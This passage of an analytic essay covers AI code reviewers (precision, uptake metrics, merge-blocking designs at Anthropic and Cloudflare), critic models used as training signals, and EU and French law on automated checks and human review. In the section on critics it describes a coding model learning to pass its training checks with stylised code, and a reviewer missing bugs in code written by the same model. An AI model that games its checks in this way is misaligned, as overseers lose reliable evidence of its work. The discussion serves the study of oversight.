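p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth posting if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A comment about a typo that would waste three minutes is never worth posting, even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes longer.

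The formula seems to favour reporting every serious suspicion, however doubtful. But alert fatigue can make F grow with each false alarm.

Precision and recall don't always trade off against each other. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the changed lines, it found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. With access to the rest of the code and the ability to run it, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

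*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which the most frequent problem with AI code review was incomplete comments, which 54% of developers encountered at least half the time.

### Four ways to count a successful comment

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI tool's comments, often with help from Codex itself, while referees at the ICLR conference adopted 17.5% of suggestions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figures.

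In an independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex had posted on 341 open-source projects. They counted 37,512 of the 53,086 labelled comments (71%) as useful because a person had marked the discussion as resolved or written that the problem was fixed.

However, engineers can resolve a discussion without repairing the bug. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a competing tool, the documented way to dismiss a comment without changing the code is to resolve its discussion. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues more generally that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault are separate outcomes. It cites a deployment at Beko, where people resolved 73.8% of automated comments.

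| Tool | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | 52.7% | Comments followed by a code change |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex on GitHub | 71% | Comments that a person marked as resolved or said were fixed |
| Beko's deployment | 73.8% | Automated comments resolved |
| Anthropic's Code Review, internal use | under 1% | Findings that engineers marked incorrect |

The last figure comes from Anthropic, as reported by InfoQ (2026). It would imply a precision above 99% only if engineers marked every wrong finding, and some probably ignore wrong findings without marking them.

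None of these figures measures precision directly. A programmer might change correct code because of a wrong comment, or ignore a correct comment to meet a deadline. The figures also depend heavily on definitions. Cynthia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved, almost the reverse of their own result.

In the study, the most common reasons people gave for rejecting comments were that the suggestion was wrong or that the author had written the code that way on purpose. But people had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long, complex ones were less likely. This could mislead a company that trains its tool to maximise uptake, because the tool could raise its score by suggesting easy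 edits and avoiding problems that need long explanations.

### Who can merge the code

By default, Anthropic's code review tool can't approve or block a change. It always reports a neutral result to GitHub, where many teams keep their code, so even a serious finding doesn't stop a merge. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". The company says 54% of its pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16% before it used the tool.

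A team can easily change this design, because the tool publishes the number of findings at each severity level in a machine-readable form. An engineer could write a short script that blocks any change that has a serious finding. The decision to merge would then be partly automated, even though the model's comments would be the same.

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the company's system, which uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers to look for problems in areas such as security and performance. A coordinating model removes duplicates and weak findings, then decides whether to approve the change. It approves changes with minor problems, withdraws its approval if several warnings suggest a risky pattern, and blocks the merge if it finds anything critical. A human reviewer can force an approval by writing "break glass"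 in a comment.

| Design | Can a comment block a merge? | Who gives approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | No | A person |
| Anthropic's tool with a team's own script | Yes | A person |
| Cloudflare's system | Yes, if the finding is critical | The system, or a person who overrides it |

In its first month, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes and made about 1.2 findings per review. Engineers used the override on 288 changes, or 0.6%, the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. But that is a share of all changes, including the many the system never blocked. If it blocked 2,000, for example, engineers could have overridden as many as 14% of the blocks. The system also checks for the override before reviewing a change, so some engineers may have used it to ship an urgent fix without waiting for findings. Others may have disagreed with a block but changed their code because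 that was easier than arguing.

Cloudflare says its system isn't a replacement for human review, "at least not yet". The system struggles to judge whether a change suits the software's overall design, and can't confirm that other systems have adapted to the change.

A rule that a person must approve each merge also doesn't guarantee that anybody examines the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. Human reviewers also wrote fewer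 comments per line on all types of code, which could mean that the code was better or that people were looking less closely.

### When the author and the critic are the same model

OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may miss the same bugs. The reader and the program that score an essay can also make the same errors, but in OpenAI's case both judgements come from one model.

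Trębacz and colleagues tested an AI code reviewer on known bugs. It found a larger share of them in human-written code than in code by Codex, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing time. The test probably understates the problem, because it used only bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, which would leave out bugs that these models tend to miss.

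They nevertheless conclude that oversight isn't getting meaningfully weaker, partly because the reviewer still produces useful comments on Codex's work. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of comments on human ones. But these rates don't account for bugs the reviewer misses. Suppose two batches of code contain 100 bugs each, and the reviewer correctly comments on 60 in the human batch and 30 in the Codex batch. If authors act on half the comments in each batch, the rates are identical, even though the reviewer misses 40 bugs in the human batch and 70 in the Codex batch.

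Related models don't always make the same mistakes. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify whether code had been tampered with. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Asking for a critique can therefore reveal a bug that a yes-or-no classifier misses.

Critic models can also fail to explain flaws that they detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A company could use a model's yes-or-no score to catch some of the flaws that its critiques leave out. But an engineer given only a score would have to search the whole code change for the flaw or trust the score.

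Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap. Cloudflare already does this, though it assigns models by the difficulty and cost of each task. Rereading a random sample of the changes that received no comments would show how many errors remain, as it would for essays on which the two scores agree.

### When the criticism becomes a training signal

A critic can also help train the model it criticises. With CriticGPT, a person reads the critique and rates the answer, and the reward model learns from that rating. If a developer instead converts the critic's output directly into a reward, the critic does more than inform a judgement, because no person can reject a false criticism before it affects the model.

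The effect of such errors can build up when a critic is used to train another model. Suppose the critic wrongly objects to 20% of correct programs that use a certain technique, and to 5% of correct programs that don't. In training, it compares pairs of correct programs, one of each kind, and rewards the one it doesn't object to. If its errors are independent, it objects to exactly one of the two programs in 23 of every 100 pairs on average, and in 19 of those 23 it objects to the program that uses the technique. Over thousands of comparisons, the model being trained would learn to avoid a technique that works.

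If people read the critiques and dismissed 80% of the false objections, only about five pairs in 100 would produce a wrong preference, but about four of those five would still count against the technique. Human review would therefore reduce the bias but not remove it. McAleese and colleagues likewise warn that their own critics may introduce consistent biases into people's ratings. They did not test whether better critiques lead to a better model, because that would have been too expensive.

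Partly for this reason, Trębacz and colleagues keep the checks used in training separate from the reviewer that engineers use. The training checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and can be oversensitive, whereas the reviewer has to avoid false alarms. If one system did both jobs, the model that writes code could learn to pass its checks by writing overly cautious or stylised code, which would also make later reviews worse.

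Some researchers replace the person in this loop with another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a setup where a strong model proposes an answer, a critic responds to it, and a weaker judge turns the exchange into a reward. As the title indicates, the exchange helped the judge. This appears to conflict with the finding that weaker models don't correct their judgements through debate, but the critic here was free to verify the answer and didn't have to argue for the opposite one. When the judge is a model, the critique informs a machine's decision and the whole process is automated.

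Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that an automated judge rate every output and people rate only a sample. People rate more of the kinds of output where the judge's ratings are less predictable. The judge's ratings supplement human ratings rather than replace them. But the method relies on people rating the sampled outputs correctly, which is hardest for the work that made a critic necessary.

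## How European law separates checking from deciding

Two European Union laws treat a system differently depending on whether it checks decisions or makes them. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of its duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use. How the Act applies to a system depends mainly on what the provider intends it to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, protects people whose personal data an organisation uses, and how it applies depends mainly on what happens to people once the system is in use. A system can therefore satisfy one law and break the other.

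### The exemption for systems that look for odd decisions

The AI Act lists *high-risk* uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and the courts. Providers of high-risk systems have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does one of four things:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
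- (b) It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- (c) It detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier patterns, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task, such as showing an official the relevant legal provisions.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't get the exemption just by requiring a person to be involved.

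Point (c) comes closest to describing an audit role. The AI Act's preamble gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Such a system might compare a teacher's marks on 120 history essays with those she gave similar essays in earlier years, and list eight that look out of line. She or the head of department would then reread those eight.

The European Commission thinks a system can play a larger role under point (c) than under the other points, because its comparison may lead a person to replace the original assessment. But it sets three limits:

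1. The person must have finished the assessment, including every necessary step.
2. The system may only compare the assessment with earlier ones. It may not work out criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
3. The human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must cover the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the system's output. The system should therefore give information about the discrepancy as well as a flag.

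The second limit will be hard to apply. A program that shows the teacher five similar essays makes a comparison, while one that displays a mark of 14 out of 20 for the essay being checked proposes a new mark. But if all five similar essays got 14, she can work out that mark herself. Many programs also find unusual decisions by first learning to predict the usual ones. It is probably safer to show the earlier essays and hide the predicted mark.

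Point (c) covers only one kind of error, a departure from earlier decisions. A check for broken rules, such as Insight's check of disability decisions, fits point (b) better. The Commission's examples for point (b) include software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. But the Commission also says that an improvement under point (b) should not change anyone's rights or economic position, and correcting a contradiction in a benefit decision could do that. The example is compatible with this condition only if the system's flag counts as the improvement and the correction a person then makes does not.

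The exemption doesn't cover AI in products that already need outside certification, because the AI Act classifies that AI as high-risk under a separate rule. Breast-screening software would normally fall under that rule as a medical device. So although the German safety net only prompted radiologists to look again, its maker couldn't rely on point (c).

### Profiling the person who decides

A system loses the exemption if it *profiles* people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, economic situation or behaviour. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored welfare applicants, would almost certainly not qualify for it.

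The person profiled can also be the decision-maker. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise fit point (c), but it is excluded because it profiles the recruiters.

This creates a problem for the teacher example, because a program that finds one teacher stricter than her colleagues seems to be evaluating her performance at work. In another example, the Commission accepts a tool that analyses officials' completed eligibility checks, but specifies that the tool doesn't evaluate staff performance. The most natural reading is that a program may flag unusual marks but may not rate teachers.

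If so, the exemption helps correct individual decisions more than it helps find differences between decision-makers. Hong's comparison of parole commissioners in California might not qualify. The AI Act would still allow such a comparison, but the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Registration, guidelines and dates

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Before selling or using an exempt system, the provider must write down its purpose, which high-risk use it falls under, which of the four conditions it meets and why it doesn't involve profiling. Authorities can ask for this assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

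The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025, but it remains, with simpler information requirements, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Registration is worth keeping because a school buying a grading check would have to rely on the provider to disclose that it had claimed the exemption if there were no database entry.

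The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, and final guidelines are due by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The duties themselves will also start later than planned. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026.

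| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as grading and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission gives systems intended for public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. The high-risk duties haven't started, so no provider has yet needed point (c) to avoid them, and its limits remain untested.

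### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

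A bank might try to avoid the ban by having an employee sign every refusal. The CJEU made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

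The Court nevertheless held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing.
3. The score affected the woman significantly, because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

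The score therefore counts as an automated decision if it plays what the Court called a "determining role", even when a person at the bank signs off. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The concern about a gap is strongest when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. A benefits office that runs its own program could explain both the score and the decision, so it is less clear how far the judgment applies to such an office.

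It is also unclear how often people must follow a score before it becomes a decision, because the Court gave no percentage. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on SCHUFA's scores.

The percentage of flags a reviewer accepts would, on its own, be a poor test of whether the reviewer really decides. Suppose a program raises 1,000 flags, of which 980 are right. A careful reviewer acts on 95% of the right flags and 5% of the wrong ones, for a total of 932. A careless reviewer who accepts about 93% of all flags without reading the files reaches about the same total. But the careless reviewer acts on about 19 of the 20 wrong flags, while the careful one acts on only one. An office that wants to show that its staff really decide should record how they respond to wrong flags.

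*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts a later case in which a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025, the Court held that someone in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling increased what an organisation has to explain once Article 22 applies, but it didn't settle how strongly someone must rely on a score for the article to apply.

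### Three invented systems under both laws

| System | Exempt under the AI Act? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| After a teacher finishes marking, a program flags unusual marks and the head of department rereads those essays | Probably, under point (c) | No, unless the head changes marks almost automatically |
| Before an official decides on a housing benefit claim, a program tells her that it resembles claims the office usually refuses | No | Only if she relies on the flag very strongly |
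| A company scores the reliability of benefit applicants, and the office refuses nearly everyone with a low score | No, because it profiles applicants | Yes, to the score itself |

The school's program qualifies for the exemption only if it just compares marks and explains the discrepancies, without rating the teacher. Even then, the exemption depends on what the provider intends the program to do, largely regardless of how the school uses it. If the head started lowering every flagged mark without reading the essay, the school could breach Article 22 of the GDPR even though the program is exempt. The school might also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act, because it would have changed the program's purpose.

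The housing benefit program doesn't meet point (c) because the official hasn't assessed anything yet. Its task isn't preparatory either, since it evaluates the particular claim. If the program only reported that the claimant had left part of the form blank, it could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task.

The reliability score could be legal. High-risk systems are allowed if they meet the requirements, and Article 22 allows a national law to authorise the automated decision if it provides suitable safeguards. The office couldn't avoid those conditions by having an official sign each refusal.

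The timing rule in point (c) may encourage offices to check decisions too late. American hearing offices run Insight on draft decisions, before the claimant hears the result. Under the Commission's interpretation, a similar European system might not qualify, because a draft isn't clearly a completed assessment. The same check would be more likely to qualify after the decision, when it helps the claimant less. An office could probably solve this by having the official finish and record the decision, then running the check before sending the letter.

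Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that claims to a human decision are about when people get involved, since people also build and use automated systems. He finds no general justification for such a right and prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Such a right would shift attention from who acts last to how well the system works. But a well-calibrated score can miss a fact that only the applicant could supply, which is one reason to let her speak to an official.

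### Whether people can do the reviewing

Point (c) depends on proper human review, but there is good reason to doubt that people will provide it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". In those seven, "meaningful" usually means that people have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. The Commission's idea of proper review is similar.

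Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. The experiments on over-reliance in breast screening also support Green's argument. Some evidence counts against it, including an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

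Green also thinks these policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and shifting the blame for mistakes onto frontline staff. He objects that an organisation can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. A year later, the SCHUFA judgment partly closed that loophole in Europe, but it doesn't help people spot wrong scores.

Green's argument about people who oversee algorithms still applies in part when an algorithm audits people, because someone has to judge whether each flag is right. A head of department who can't tell a correct flag from a wrong one won't improve the marks, even if the review counts as meaningful under the law.

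The best reply is that the two designs have different results when the reviewer does nothing. An official who doesn't check an automated refusal lets the machine's mistake stand, whereas one who ignores a flag on a colleague's decision leaves that decision as it would have been without the program. In the hardship fund example, ignoring every flag from the weaker program left the original 100 errors, while accepting every flag raised the total to 130. By requiring a written reason, based on the file, before anyone changes a flagged decision, an office can make officials more likely to err by ignoring flags than by accepting them unchecked.

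This reply doesn't work if the office removes another safeguard when it introduces the check, for example if a testing organisation replaces a second essay reader with a program. Ignoring the program's flags would then leave more errors than before. It also doesn't show that a check is worth introducing.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. For a system that checks decisions, that evidence should include how often reviewers act on correct flags and how often they act on incorrect ones. The Social Security Administration put Insight into its hearing offices without collecting this evidence.

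### France's ban on profiling judges

Outsiders can't always gather such evidence themselves. Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban is part of the rules for making court decisions freely available online, so it mainly affects researchers, companies and others outside the courts.

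France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban two days before the law was signed. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and help litigants choose a court strategically, which could distort the justice system. Comparisons between judges can also be unfair. A newspaper could present a judge who refuses 80% of asylum appeals as biased because a colleague refuses 50%, even if she receives weaker cases.

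Judges exercise public power, however, and people have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the outcome of their case depends on who hears it. The ban also stops careful researchers who could adjust for differences between cases. It would forbid a study of French judges like Hong's study of parole commissioners. Even a study that published no names could break the law if it used them to group each judge's decisions. A large law firm can still learn judges' habits from years in court, but someone with a single case cannot.

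The ban therefore seems broader than its reasons require. The pressure and court-shopping that worried the Constitutional Council come mostly from publishing or selling results about named judges. France could have banned only that and still let researchers measure how much outcomes vary between judges, with codes in place of names.
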